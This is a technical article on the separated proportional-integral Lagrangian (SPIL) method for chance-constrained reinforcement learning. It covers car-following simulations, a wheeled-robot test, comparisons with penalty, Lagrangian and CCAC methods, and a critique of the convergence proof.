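# Chance-constrained reinforcement learning with a separated proportional-integral Lagrangian (SPIL)

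## Chance constraints and the methods that came first

The separated proportional-integral Lagrangian (SPIL) is a method for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. SPIL trains the controller of a car or robot to earn as much reward as it can while keeping the probability of an unsafe event below a chosen level. Baiyu Peng, Shengbo Eben Li and colleagues, most of them at Tsinghua University in Beijing, developed SPIL. *Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian for Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Peng, Mu and colleagues, 2021) set out the method, and *Model-Based Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian* (Peng, Duan and colleagues, 2022) added a convergence proof and tests on a real robot.

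### The car-following problem

The group's usual test is a simulated car that drives behind another. Following closely cuts wind drag, but the gap should stay above 2 m. The state consists of the following car's speed, the front car's speed, and the gap. Every 0.1 s the controller picks an acceleration between −4 and 3 m/s². The policy, which maps the state to that action, is a small neural network, and training adjusts its weights, θ. The earliest version of the task appears in *Model-Based Actor-Critic with Chance Constraint for Stochastic System* (Peng, Mu and colleagues, 2020). Its reward at each step is 0.2 times the following car's speed minus 0.05 times the gap, so a car doing 5 m/s with a gap of 6 m earns 1.0 − 0.3 = 0.7.

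A dynamic model computes the next state from the current state, the action and some random noise. If the front car drives at 6 m/s in this example, the gap grows to 6.1 m on average, and the noise typically shifts it by 0.1 m either way. A rollout is one simulated trajectory of the policy through the model. Because the model is a known formula, training can differentiate through it to compute how a small change in each network weight would alter the reward many steps later. Rollouts stop after N steps, and a second network, the critic, estimates the reward after that point. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, so with γ = 0.98 and N = 80, the critic's estimate has a weight of about 0.2.

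The formal problem is then:

maximise J(π) = E[ Σ γ^t r(s_t, a_t) ], summing over t = 0, 1, 2, …

subject to p_s(π) = Pr[ h(s_t) < 0 for every t = 1, …, N ] ≥ 1 − δ

Here π is the policy, r is the reward, and h is a function that is negative in safe states (in the car task, h is 2 minus the gap). The safe probability p_s is the probability that every step of an N-step trajectory is safe, and the chance constraint requires p_s to be at least 1 − δ.

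The constraint is joint, so it covers the whole trajectory and is much stricter than a limit on each step. If breaches at different steps were independent, a policy that is 99.9% safe at each step would get through 80 steps without a breach only about 92% of the time.

The probability is taken over starting states as well as noise. A policy that is always safe from 90% of starting states and never safe from the rest meets a 90% requirement, but it would fail a statewise constraint, which must hold separately from every state where safety is possible. The probability is also calculated under the model, though Peng and colleagues argue that a policy that is safe under a reasonable noise term will usually be safe in practice. They also assume that if the horizon N is long enough, the policy will stay safe beyond it, and they leave a strict theory of this to future work.

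Cordiano, He and De Schutter (2026) point out in *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* that the best policy under a joint chance constraint may have to depend on the history of the trajectory, and may even have to randomise. The Tsinghua policies can do neither, because they map the current state to a single action.

### Why a limit on probability

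In their 2022 paper, Peng and colleagues sort safety constraints into three kinds. An expected-cost constraint keeps the average cumulative cost below a threshold. A worst-case constraint must hold under every possible disturbance. A chance constraint must hold with a set probability.

Constraints on expected cost are popular, but the SPIL paper argues that satisfying a constraint on average is too weak for engineering, because the probability of a violation is then roughly 50%. That figure holds when the quantity is distributed symmetrically around an average equal to the limit, but not in general. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, put the objection better by noting that an expected-cost limit can allow a violation in every trajectory, as long as the total amount stays under the threshold. However, Mestres, Gabbita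 and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that with a suitable cost, an expected-cost constraint can imply the chance constraint, even though the two formulations are not equivalent. Boole's inequality, below, supplies such a cost.

Peng and colleagues object that worst-case constraints tend to be overly conservative and work only with bounded noise. In the car task, for example, noise can take up to 0.5 m off the gap in one step, five times the typical amount, and a worst-case policy would have to leave room for that at every step. A chance constraint lets the user choose the level of risk to suit the task.

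The chance-constrained formulation also has a drawback that the Tsinghua papers do not discuss. Its objective averages reward over all trajectories, including the unsafe ones, so a policy can raise its average reward through the failures it is permitted. Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, simulated a delivery robot that had to reach its target safely with probability 0.6. The standard chance-constrained policy occasionally "gave up" on the delivery because failed runs had a low cost, and otherwise took a long, safe route. Its successful runs had an average cost of 21.8, which fell to 19.7 when the objective counted only successful runs.

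### Penalty and Lagrangian methods

Write Δ = 1 − δ − p_s for the violation, the shortfall between the required and the estimated safe probability. The two established families of method both update the policy at iteration k by

θ_k = θ_{k−1} + α (∇J + λ_k ∇p_s)

where α is a step size, ∇J is the change in the weights that raises reward fastest, and ∇p_s the change that raises the safe probability fastest. The multiplier λ_k sets how much safety counts relative to reward. The methods differ only in how they choose it.

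The penalty method subtracts ½ K_P max(Δ, 0)² from the objective, for some constant K_P. Differentiating gives

λ_k = K_P max(Δ, 0)

so that safety counts in proportion to the current violation. The Lagrangian method instead treats λ as a variable that rises for as long as the constraint fails:

λ_k = max(λ_{k−1} + K_I Δ, 0)

Here K_I is a learning rate, and λ is in effect a running sum of past violations.

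In the penalty method, the penalty weight λ falls to zero as the policy reaches the required safety level. Suppose that reward and safety balance at that level when λ = 1. With K_P = 10, λ reaches 1 only at a violation of 0.1, so training for 90% safety settles at 80%. With K_P = 1000, the remaining violation is 0.001, but a change of 0.01 in the safe probability moves λ by 10, and the policy swings back and forth across the limit. Peng and colleagues report both unmet constraints with small penalties and oscillation with large ones.

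A running sum can hold λ at 1 with no violation at all, which solves the first problem. But it reacts late. While the policy is unsafe, every iteration adds to the sum, so λ is at its highest when the policy reaches the required level. The policy then overshoots and becomes too cautious. The sum shrinks, λ drops too low, and the cycle can start again. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020), from a different group, also reports oscillation, or overshoot that was slow to settle, in a majority of the environments of Safety Gym, a suite of simulated robot tasks. Its limits were on cumulative cost rather than probability, but its multiplier rule was the same kind of running sum.

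### Boole's inequality and the price of caution

Both rules need ∇p_s, which is hard to get. We can estimate p_s by running M rollouts and counting the m safe ones, but the count does not vary smoothly with the network's weights. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, 2019) avoided this difficulty by replacing the joint probability with a sum. Its Lagrangian method is model-free, meaning it learns from sampled trajectories without a dynamic model.

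The replacement rests on Boole's inequality, which states that the probability of at least one of several events is no greater than the sum of their separate probabilities. Applied to breaches of the safety limit, it gives

p_s = 1 − Pr[ a breach at step 1, or step 2, …, or step N ] ≥ 1 − Σ Pr[ a breach at step t ] = 1 − J_c

The quantity J_c is the expected number of breaching steps in a trajectory. If J_c ≤ δ, then p_s ≥ 1 − δ, so the chance constraint holds. Since J_c adds up over steps as reward does, ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms can handle it.

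The bound is conservative because J_c counts every breaching step and breaches come in runs. A car that has drifted to 1.9 m will probably still be too close a tenth of a second later. Suppose a policy breaches in one rollout out of ten and stays too close for ten steps each time. It is 90% safe, but J_c = 1, so the bound guarantees only p_s ≥ 0. To bring J_c down to 0.1 without shortening the breaches, the policy must cut unsafe rollouts to one in a hundred, making it 99% safe when the user asked for 90%.

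Chen and colleagues prove that the reward lost this way is at most about δ times the optimal multiplier of the stricter problem, given a sufficiently flexible policy class and a long horizon. The loss therefore tends to shrink as the safety requirement tightens, although the multiplier also depends on δ and grows when safety is hard to achieve.

Sums need not be conservative, either. Cordiano and colleagues add a memory variable to the state and count only the first breach of each trajectory. A trajectory can have only one first breach, so the probabilities of a first breach at each step add up to exactly the probability of any breach. In the example above, the sum would be 0.1, which is the correct value.

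### Chance constrained actor-critic

The Tsinghua group took a different way out in 2020. Their chance constrained actor-critic (CCAC) uses Boole's bound to find a direction of improvement, but not to decide whether the policy is safe enough. For the decision it uses the counted estimate m/M. Its update is

θ_{k+1} = θ_k + α (∇J − b_k max(1 − δ − p_s, 0) ∇J_c)

This is a penalty method that uses −∇J_c in place of ∇p_s. Once the safe probability, estimated by counting, reaches 1 − δ, the safety term vanishes and the policy is trained on reward alone, whatever the value of J_c. To make J_c differentiable, Peng and colleagues replace the yes-or-no breach count with a smooth S-shaped function of h. Lowering J_c is not guaranteed to raise p_s, because fewer breaching steps need not mean fewer breaching trajectories. The group wrote in its first SPIL paper that such substitutes lack sufficient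 theoretical support.

The penalty factor b_k grows during training. In the car task, it starts at 1,000 and rises by 1% per iteration until it reaches its cap of 10,000, after about 232 iterations. The idea comes from exterior point methods in optimisation, which approach the permitted region from outside as the penalty increases. Because the resulting weights can become too large, the implementation uses the relative weights of the reward and safety terms.

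Peng and colleagues tested CCAC on the car task with N = 80, or 8 s of driving, and 8,192 rollouts per iteration. They compared it with the model-free primal-dual method of Paternain and colleagues and with penalty methods with fixed weights of 10 and 20. They also compared it with two techniques from control engineering, stochastic model predictive control and shielding. Stochastic model predictive control solves a new optimisation problem over predicted futures at every step, and shielding corrects an unconstrained network's action to a nearby safe one. Both also relied on Boole's inequality.

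| Method | Safe, 90% required | Reward | Safe, 99.9% required | Reward | Time per step (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCAC | 90.28% | 50.17 | 99.88% | 44.04 | 0.051 |
| Model-free primal-dual | 99.72% | 31.84 | 99.43% | 29.89 | 0.057 |
| Fixed penalty, weight 10 | 0.18% | 196.10 | 0.18% | 196.10 | 0.051 |
| Fixed penalty, weight 20 | 100.00% | 43.07 | 100.00% | 43.07 | 0.051 |
| Stochastic model predictive control | 99.41% | 43.50 | 99.95% | 42.15 | 8.168 |
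| Shielding | 91.84% | 42.67 | 91.89% | 42.65 | 4.936 |

CCAC landed just above the 90% requirement and earned the most of any method that met it. The primal-dual policy was far safer than necessary and earned 18 points less. Peng and colleagues attribute this to Boole's bound, but their table suggests that the bound explains less than half of the gap. The policy trained with a fixed penalty of 20 had practically no breaches, so it also satisfies Boole's constraint, and it earned 43.07. At least 11 of the 18 points must therefore have some other cause, most likely weaker training without a model. The learning curves are consistent with this, since the model-free method needed about 5,000 iterations to converge and CCAC needed fewer than 1,000.

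A fixed penalty weight is hard to tune by hand. Halving it from 20 to 10 took the policy from perfectly safe to almost never safe, with a reward of 196.10. The simulation doesn't stop the car at a collision, and a negative gap raises the reward, so this policy probably got its score by driving through the car in front. This is an extreme case of the incentive that Schmid and colleagues describe. CCAC's reward of 50.17 is also an average over safe and unsafe rollouts, so some of its lead at 90% may come from the tenth of rollouts that failed.

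A trained network takes 0.051 ms to choose an action, while stochastic model predictive control takes 8.168 ms, about 160 times as long. Both fit easily into the 100 ms between decisions in this small problem, but the difference would matter more with a larger model or a slower processor.

CCAC did less well under the 99.9% requirement. It reached 99.88%, just short, and its reward was only 2% higher than that of the fixed penalty of 20, which met the requirement. Peng and colleagues argue that a slight shortfall makes little difference because the threshold is "just a measurement of the safety level, instead of a physical quantity". They add that the safe probability stayed within 0.5% of the threshold, and that estimating it by sampling inevitably produces some fluctuation.

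This tolerance is reasonable for the final figure. With 8,192 rollouts, 99.9% permits eight unsafe ones and 99.88% corresponds to about ten, a difference well within sampling noise. The tolerance is too loose as a general standard, because a policy half a percentage point below 99.9% fails six times as often as the user allowed. The primal-dual method's 99.43% would also be acceptable under it. Sampling noise also weakens any claim that a trained policy meets its limit. In *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, Lu and Yi (2026) count CCAC and SPIL among the methods that are useful in practice but typically lack finite-sample guarantees for the policy that training selects.

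Noise may not fully explain the shortfall. CCAC is a penalty method, and because its penalty factor stops growing at 10,000, some violation has to remain wherever reward and safety conflict. A running sum of violations would remove the remaining violation if one could keep the sum from overshooting.

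## How to train a policy with the separated PI Lagrangian

### Training as a control problem

A car's cruise control compares the measured speed with the speed the driver chose and adjusts the throttle. A proportional controller opens the throttle in proportion to the shortfall in speed, and on a hill it settles below the chosen speed. An integral controller opens it in proportion to the running total of past shortfalls, and can hold the chosen speed on a hill but often overshoots. A proportional-integral (PI) controller combines the two.

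Peng and colleagues describe chance-constrained training in the same terms. The multiplier λ is the control input, like the throttle, and the safe probability p_s is the output, like the speed. The violation Δ is the shortfall. The penalty method is then a proportional controller and the Lagrangian method is an integral controller, and each has the weaknesses of its controller type.

Adam Stooke, Joshua Achiam and Pieter Abbeel had already taken this view in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, which introduced a multiplier with proportional, integral and derivative (PID) terms. The derivative term grows with how fast the cost is rising, so it can act before the cost reaches its limit. The proportional term damps the oscillations, as it did on a simulated four-legged robot at all four cost limits that Stooke and colleagues tried. A much larger K_I also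 removed the oscillations, but the multiplier then jumped between extremes and the robot earned less reward.

Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues later extended this work beyond reinforcement learning in *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (2024). They found that their PI controller reliably steadied the multiplier, but momentum, a common technique that carries part of each update into the next, did not.

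SPIL keeps the proportional and integral terms and drops the derivative term. It applies them to a safe probability instead of an average cost, and it computes the safety gradient by differentiating through the dynamic model. It also adds integral separation, which slows or stops the integral term's running sum while the violation is large.

### One training iteration

Each iteration of SPIL has seven steps:

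1. Run M rollouts of N steps each with the current policy. For the car, Peng and colleagues used M = 4,096 and N = 40, or 4 s of driving.
2. Count the m rollouts that never breach the safety limit, and estimate p_s = m/M.
3. Compute the violation, Δ = 1 − δ − p_s. It is negative when the policy is safer than required.
4. Update the running sum, I ← max(I + K_S Δ, 0), which starts at zero. The factor K_S is 0 if Δ is above ε1, β if Δ is between ε2 and ε1, and 1 if Δ is at or below ε2.
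5. Set the multiplier, λ = max(K_P Δ + K_I I, 0).
6. Update the critic.
7. Update the policy, θ ← θ + α/(1+λ) · (∇J + λ ∇p_s).

Training stops when neither network changes by more than a small tolerance. With K_I = 0 the procedure reduces to the penalty method, and with K_P = 0 and no separation it reduces to the Lagrangian method.

In step 6, the critic's target for the start of each rollout is the discounted reward over the N steps plus γ^N times the critic's estimate at the end. Training reduces the squared difference between this target and the critic's estimate at the start. With γ = 0.99 and N = 40, the estimate at the end has a weight of 0.67, so a poor critic can badly distort the reward gradient. The critic does not directly affect the estimate of p_s, which comes from the rollouts alone.

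The gradients in step 7 come from applying the chain rule backwards through each rollout. In the car model, an extra 1 m/s² of acceleration at the first step raises the speed by 0.1 m/s from then on. If later accelerations stay the same, the gap after 40 steps is 0.39 m smaller. Automatic differentiation software computes these effects for every action and network weight.

The factor 1/(1+λ), which Stooke and colleagues also used, keeps the step size steady. It weights reward by 1/(1+λ) and safety by λ/(1+λ), which add up to 1. Without it, a large multiplier λ would make the step very large.

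This example uses the group's settings for the car: K_P = 15, K_I = 0.6, β = 0.3, ε1 = 0.2 and ε2 = 0.05. The required safe probability is 0.999. The example has three iterations, which is enough to show each value of K_S, but a real policy would need many to improve this much.

| Estimated p_s | Violation Δ | K_S | Running sum I | Multiplier λ | Weight on safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.499 | 0 | 0 | 7.49 | 88% |
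| 0.85 | 0.149 | 0.3 | 0.045 | 2.26 | 69% |
| 0.97 | 0.029 | 1 | 0.074 | 0.48 | 32% |

In the first row, the violation is above ε1, so the sum stays at zero and λ = 15 × 0.499 ≈ 7.49. In the second, the sum grows by 0.3 × 0.149 ≈ 0.045, and λ = 15 × 0.149 + 0.6 × 0.045 ≈ 2.26. In the third, the whole violation of 0.029 is added to the sum, which becomes 0.074, and λ = 15 × 0.029 + 0.6 × 0.074 ≈ 0.48.

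The proportional term supplies at least 90% of λ in every row. Close to the limit, the proportional term shrinks toward zero and the sum supplies most of λ. For example, if reward and safety balance at λ = 0.3, the sum has to reach 0.5 before the policy can meet the requirement.

### Why the sum needs separation

A safe probability cannot exceed 1, so when the required probability is close to 1, the sum can rise quickly but only fall slowly. With a requirement of 0.999 and no separation, a policy with p_s = 0.5 adds 0.499 to the sum in every iteration, so the sum reaches 5 after about ten iterations. Once every rollout is safe, Δ = 0.999 − 1 = −0.001, and the sum takes about 5,000 iterations to return to zero.

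The group's training runs on the car lasted only about 700 iterations. Even if all of them were perfectly safe, the sum would still be 4.3 at the end and λ about 2.6, leaving safety with 72% of the weight. Under a 90% requirement, the same sum would fall by 0.1 per iteration and reach zero in 50, so this problem, which control engineers call integrator windup, mostly affects strict safety requirements.

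With separation, the sum can grow by at most β × ε1 = 0.06 per iteration. An unsafe policy becomes safer mainly through the proportional term, which leaves no accumulated error to reduce later. Peng and colleagues tested this by starting from deliberately unsafe policies, and found that policies trained without separation stayed overcautious for a long time.

In the formula, K_S depends only on the violation, but Peng and colleagues are inconsistent about what triggers separation. In the 2022 paper, they list among their contributions a technique that acts when the integral value "exceeds a predetermined threshold", and they use similar wording in the published 2021 paper. In the preprint of the 2021 paper, they correctly say that separation happens when the feedback error is large.

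In the first few iterations, a rule based on the size of the sum would let it climb to the threshold, while the formula keeps it at zero. However, the formula does not limit the sum. A violation that stays at 0.04 counts in full and adds 4 to the sum over 100 iterations, so it may be safer to add a cap as well.

### A smooth stand-in for the safety count

Since the count behind p_s does not vary smoothly with the network's weights, step 7 uses the gradient of a smooth approximation instead. Let z = −h(s), which is the gap minus 2 m in the car task, so that z is positive in safe states. The indicator function is 1 for a safe state and 0 for an unsafe one. SPIL replaces it with

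φ(z, τ) = (1 + b1 τ) / (1 + b2 τ exp(−z/τ))

This is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to slightly above 1, and τ sets its width. Multiplying the values of φ over the N steps of a rollout and averaging over rollouts gives

Φ(π, τ) = E[ φ(−h(s_1), τ) × … × φ(−h(s_N), τ) ]

If true indicators replaced φ, the product would be 1 for a safe rollout and 0 for an unsafe one, so the average would be exactly p_s. The product also avoids the double counting in Boole's bound, because it cannot fall below zero no matter how long a breach lasts.

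*Analytic approximation and differentiability of joint chance constraints* (Geletu, Hoffmann and Li, 2019) provides the justification for using ∇Φ. It proved that the gradients of such smooth approximations converge uniformly as τ shrinks to zero, so the joint probability is continuously differentiable and ∇Φ equals ∇p_s in the limit. This is a firmer basis than CCAC had, since CCAC followed the gradient of a different quantity. However, the theorem only covers the limit, and training uses a fixed τ.

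The constants b1 and b2 must satisfy b2 ≤ b1/(1+b1), a condition given in *Chance Constrained Optimization of Elliptic PDE Systems with a Smoothing Convex Approximation* (Geletu, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2020), which uses the same function. This keeps φ above the indicator everywhere and makes it decrease towards the indicator as τ shrinks.

The 2021 SPIL paper states a strict version of this condition, but the values in its table, b1 = 0.45 and b2 = 1, violate it, because b2 would have to be below 0.31. The 2022 paper has b1 = 1 and b2 = 0.45, which is below the bound of 0.5, so the two values are probably swapped in the earlier table. The effect on the car task would be small, since the midpoint of the curve moves by less than a millimetre.

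### Choosing τ

The curve falls to half its maximum at z = τ ln(b2 τ), which is always on the unsafe side of the safety limit. This point is about 8 mm past the limit for the car (τ = 0.001) and about 0.24 m past it for the group's real robot (τ = 0.07).

The car's curve is close to a true indicator. It drops from 95% to 5% of its maximum between about 5 and 11 mm past the limit, so nearly all of the safety gradient comes from rollouts whose closest approach falls in that band. This makes sense, because a small policy change can only alter p_s by moving borderline rollouts across the limit. But few rollouts are borderline. A car closing at 0.1 m/s covers 10 mm in one step and can skip most of the band, and a rollout that ends up 10 cm too close contributes almost nothing.

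A larger τ draws on more rollouts but is less accurate. In *Solving Chance-Constrained Problems via a Smooth Sample-Based Nonlinear Approximation*, Peña-Ordieres, Luedtke and Wächter (2019) found the same trade-off with a related method, where a narrow curve reduced bias and a wide one reduced variance and computing time. Peng and colleagues report that any τ from 0.001 to 0.1 worked acceptably for the car.

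The robot's curve is a very loose approximation. The robot had to keep its centre more than 0.9 m from the centre of a moving obstacle, and the two would touch at 0.8 m. At 0.8 m, φ is still about 0.95, and it falls to half its maximum only at 0.66 m, where the two would overlap. Each factor can reach 1.07, so the product over a safe 25-step rollout can be as high as 5.4, which is too high for a probability.

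SPIL can tolerate this because φ affects only the gradient. More distance always raises Φ, so the gradient still favours keeping clear of the obstacle. SPIL estimates p_s by counting breaches of the actual limit, without smoothing, and uses that estimate to compute the violation and the multiplier. If training used Φ to decide whether the policy was safe enough, the policy could pass even if the robot regularly broke its limit.

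### Signs of trouble in training

If the running sum stays at zero while the violation stays above ε1, the proportional term is too weak. With the car settings, λ is 3 at a violation of 0.2. If that multiplier is not enough to bring the violation down to 0.2, training settles above 0.2 and the sum never starts to grow, which leaves SPIL as only a penalty method. Raising K_P should fix this. Raising ε1 should too, but it would also increase windup.

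A safe probability stuck near zero despite a large multiplier suggests that the safety gradient has vanished. The policy in the CCAC tests that apparently drove through the car in front would have this problem under SPIL with a small τ, because every rollout would end far past the limit and ∇Φ would be too close to zero for any multiplier to compensate. A larger τ or a safer starting policy would help.

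Peña-Ordieres and colleagues address such flat regions more thoroughly by constraining a quantile instead of a probability. For the car, this would mean taking the smallest gap in each rollout and requiring the value that 99.9% of rollouts exceed to be at least 2 m. The requirement is the same, but the shortfall is now in metres, so it still changes with the policy when every rollout is unsafe. In a one-variable test, a standard solver needed six iterations with the quantile form, regardless of the bounds on the variable. With the probability form, it took up to 36 iterations, and it failed when the variable had no bounds.

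Far-off states can also crash the program. In 32-bit arithmetic, exp(−z/τ) overflows once the car is about 9 cm too close, which can turn the gradient into an invalid number. φ is a shifted logistic curve, (1 + b1 τ) / (1 + exp(−x)) with x = z/τ − ln(b2 τ), so computing it with a library's overflow-safe logistic function avoids the problem.

Sometimes the violation shrinks, but far too slowly. If the policy adjusts quickly and reward and safety balance at a fixed λ, each iteration removes a fraction K_I/(K_P + K_I) of the remaining violation. With the car settings, that fraction is about 4%, so the violation halves in about 18 iterations. For the robot, Peng and colleagues used K_P = 60 and K_I = 0.02, so halving would take about 2,100 iterations. Unless the robot's training ran for thousands of iterations, the integral term cannot have made much difference.

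Small, intermittent violations under a tight limit may just be sampling error. With 4,096 rollouts and δ = 0.001, the limit allows four unsafe rollouts, and a fifth counts as a violation. The standard error of p_s is about 0.0005, or two rollouts, so a policy exactly at the limit could easily have one unsafe rollout in one iteration and seven in another. A policy that fails twice as often as allowed would still have four or fewer unsafe rollouts about 9% of the time.

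This noise has little effect on training, since with K_P = 15 an error of 0.0005 moves λ by less than 0.01. Stooke and colleagues smoothed their proportional term to cope with noisy estimates, but smoothing is less necessary in SPIL because each estimate uses thousands of rollouts. The noise matters more when choosing which policy to keep. Picking the best of several hundred iterations by the same count would favour policies that scored well by chance, so the chosen policy needs a larger test on new rollouts. With 100,000 of them, the standard error falls to 0.0001.

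## What the simulations, the robot tests and the proof show

### The car simulation

Peng and colleagues tested SPIL on a slightly different car task from the one they used for CCAC. Its model has three variables:

following speed ← following speed + 0.1 a

front speed ← front speed + 0.1 ξ

gap ← gap + 0.1 (front speed − following speed)

Here a is the acceleration that the policy chooses, and ξ is random noise. The noise now changes the front car's speed instead of the gap, so its effect builds up. Over the 40 steps of a rollout, the front car typically gains or loses about 0.5 m/s. The reward at each step is 0.2 times the following car's speed, minus 0.1 times the gap, minus 0.02a² to discourage harsh driving.

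The group compared SPIL (K_P = 15, K_I = 0.6) with penalty methods at K_P = 12 and K_P = 80, and with a Lagrangian method at K_I = 18. They trained each five times under a 90% requirement and five times under a 99.9% requirement. All four methods differentiated through the model, so they differed only in the rule for the multiplier λ.

Neither penalty method met either requirement. The one with K_P = 12 earned more reward than SPIL, but only by allowing more violations. The one with K_P = 80 came closer to the limit but oscillated, especially under the 90% requirement. The Lagrangian method largely met the requirements but oscillated under the 90% requirement. SPIL met both requirements without periodic oscillation and earned more reward than the Lagrangian method. Peng and colleagues report in the conference paper that SPIL also earned more than the penalty method with K_P = 80.

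Penalty methods have particular trouble with strict safety requirements. If reward and safety balance at λ = 0.3, a K_P of 80 leaves the failure probability about 0.004 above the limit. That hardly matters when the limit allows 10% of rollouts to fail, but under a 99.9% safety requirement the policy fails nearly five times as often as allowed.

The comparison is good evidence that the proportional and integral terms work better together than either does alone. It is weaker evidence that SPIL outperforms competing methods, because it leaves out CCAC and the PID method of Stooke and colleagues. The researchers also tested the policies in the same model they used for training, so the results don't show how well SPIL performs when the model is wrong.

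In the conference paper, Peng and colleagues rescale the safety gradient to the length of the reward gradient before combining the two. This matters to anyone repeating the experiment because it changes the meaning of λ, so that reward and safety affect the weights equally when λ = 1. The journal's algorithm omits the step, but the journal's experiments probably used it too, since the sensitivity results in the two papers are nearly identical.

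### Sensitivity to the settings

The group varied K_P, K_I and β one at a time under the 90% requirement, with five runs per setting. The preprint of the journal paper, also by Peng and colleagues, gives these figures for K_P:

| K_P | Reward | Safe probability |
|---|---|---|
| 3.75 | 22.27 ± 0.56 | 89.5 ± 0.1% |
| 7.5 | 21.86 ± 0.67 | 90.2 ± 0.3% |
| 15 (chosen) | 23.01 ± 0.96 | 90.0 ± 1.8% |
| 30 | 21.91 ± 1.60 | 91.6 ± 1.8% |
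| 60 | 21.49 ± 1.61 | 88.2 ± 6.6% |

Peng and colleagues conclude that SPIL is relatively insensitive to its settings, with a worst-case loss of 1.8% in safe probability and 6.5% in reward. The reward figure is slightly too low, because the reward at β = 0.2 was 21.25, which is 7.6% below the best. More seriously, both figures compare averages over five runs. At K_P = 60 the average safe probability is 88.2%, but the spread of 6.6 points means that some runs were probably much less safe. A run 6.6 points below the average, at 81.6%, would fail almost twice as often as the user allowed.

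Even the chosen setting averages 90.0% with a spread of 1.8 points, so some of its runs must have ended below the requirement. Six of the 13 settings averaged less than 90%. A PI controller should produce this pattern, since it steers towards a target from both sides. A user who needs at least 90% should therefore train with a somewhat higher target.

The chosen setting's reward may also owe something to luck. Every other setting in the preprint's table earned between 21.25 and 22.27, including the nearest ones on each side. If reward changes smoothly with the settings, the true figure for the chosen one is probably closer to 22 than to 23. (The conference paper has 22.77 for K_I = 1.2 where the preprint has 21.77, so one of them contains a misprint.)

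The table doesn't cover the 99.9% requirement, where the settings should matter more. Windup lasts far longer there, so a poor choice of K_I or β could spoil a whole training run.

### Integral separation and model-based gradients

To test integral separation, Peng and colleagues picked five starting policies with a safe probability below 0.5 and trained each for about 800 iterations under the 99.9% requirement. Without separation, the running sum rose sharply at the start, and the policies became 100% safe but received little reward. With separation, they met the requirement and received more reward.

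The test confirms that windup occurs and that separation prevents it. But the group chose the starting policies to provoke windup, so the test doesn't show how much separation helps from an ordinary start. They also didn't compare separation with simpler remedies, such as capping the sum. Work on constrained optimisation more generally has since addressed windup too, and *SPPID* (2026) includes a PI controller with its own anti-windup rule.

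In another test, Peng and colleagues replaced the model-based safety gradient with an estimate from proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard model-free algorithm. The original SPIL reached 99.9% safety in about 250 iterations, at least five times faster than the PPO version. They say the PPO version is slower because it must learn to predict safety costs before it can improve the policy.

SPIL may have needed more simulation than the PPO version, even though it took fewer iterations. The group counts an iteration as 4,096 state-action pairs for both versions, but SPIL as they describe it simulates 4,096 rollouts of 40 steps per iteration, or 163,840 steps. If the PPO version used only 4,096 steps per iteration, SPIL needed eight times as many simulated steps in total, despite taking a fifth as many iterations. The difference is unimportant when simulation takes little compute, but it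 would matter if each step had to come from a real car.

### The robot test

In the journal paper, a robot with two driven wheels had to follow a straight line at 0.3 m/s without getting too close to a second, moving robot. Peng and colleagues required a 99% probability that the distance between the robots' centres would stay above 0.9 m for 25 steps of 0.4 s, or 10 s in all. They trained one policy in simulation and ran it on the real robot in five scenarios.

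In the first three scenarios, the obstacle moved predictably. The robot passed a slow obstacle on the left, stopped to let a faster one pass, and avoided a third on the right, and every time step was safe. In the fourth scenario, the obstacle suddenly turned towards the robot, which swerved right and then returned to its line. In the fifth, the obstacle was made to block the way back, and the robot had to keep going in the wrong direction until it found an opening. The distance between the robots fell below 0.9 m in both of these scenarios, but they did not collide.

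Peng and colleagues call the loss of safety inevitable because the obstacle was deliberately moving towards the robot. This is a fair defence of the policy, since the training model assumed that the obstacle would keep its current speed and turning rate apart from small random changes, so the 99% requirement did not cover a deliberate attack. For the same reason, the two hardest scenarios tested how well the policy handled behaviour outside its training model, rather than whether SPIL delivers the safety level that the user sets.

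Five scenarios are too few to test a 99% requirement. A policy that is safe 55% of the time would pass all five independent trials about 5% of the time. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1% would take about 300 trials without a failure. The group reports the share of safe time steps in each run. This measure is less strict than the constraint, under which one unsafe step makes the whole trajectory unsafe.

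The test also made perception easier. The robot located itself with a laser scanner, but the obstacle transmitted its own motion to the robot, so the policy never had to rely on a noisy estimate of where the obstacle was heading. The group set the model's noise levels from experience instead of measuring them, and they describe the model as "relatively naive and inaccurate". They did not run a penalty or Lagrangian policy on the robot for comparison. The integral term probably had little effect at the robot's settings, so the test may provide little evidence about combining the proportional and integral terms. The group did not try the method on a road vehicle, although driving is its main example.

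### The convergence theorem

The journal paper also offers a proof that SPIL converges to a locally optimal policy that meets the constraint. Peng and colleagues first treat the constraint as an equality, p = 0, where p is the violation. They then replace the training iterations with continuous motion, where a prime marks the rate of change:

θ′ = α (∇J − λ∇p)

λ′ = K_P p′ + K_I p

Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

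θ″ + α M θ′ + α K_I p ∇p = 0

with M = −∇²J + λ∇²p + K_P ∇p∇pᵀ

The symbol ∇² stands for the matrix of second derivatives, which describes curvature. The equation has the same form as that of a weight on a spring. The last term is the spring, which pulls the policy towards the safety limit, and M supplies the friction. The energy of the system is

v = ½ |θ′|² + ½ α K_I p²

and it changes at the rate −α θ′ᵀMθ′. If M is positive definite, meaning that it produces friction in every direction, the energy keeps falling until the weights stop moving and the violation is zero. At that point ∇J = λ∇p, so no small change in the weights can raise the reward without breaking the constraint.

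The proof makes strong assumptions. Training must start close to the optimum, in a region where the violation never exceeds ε2, so integral separation has no effect. Every estimate of reward, safe probability and gradient must be perfect, and M must be positive definite throughout the region.

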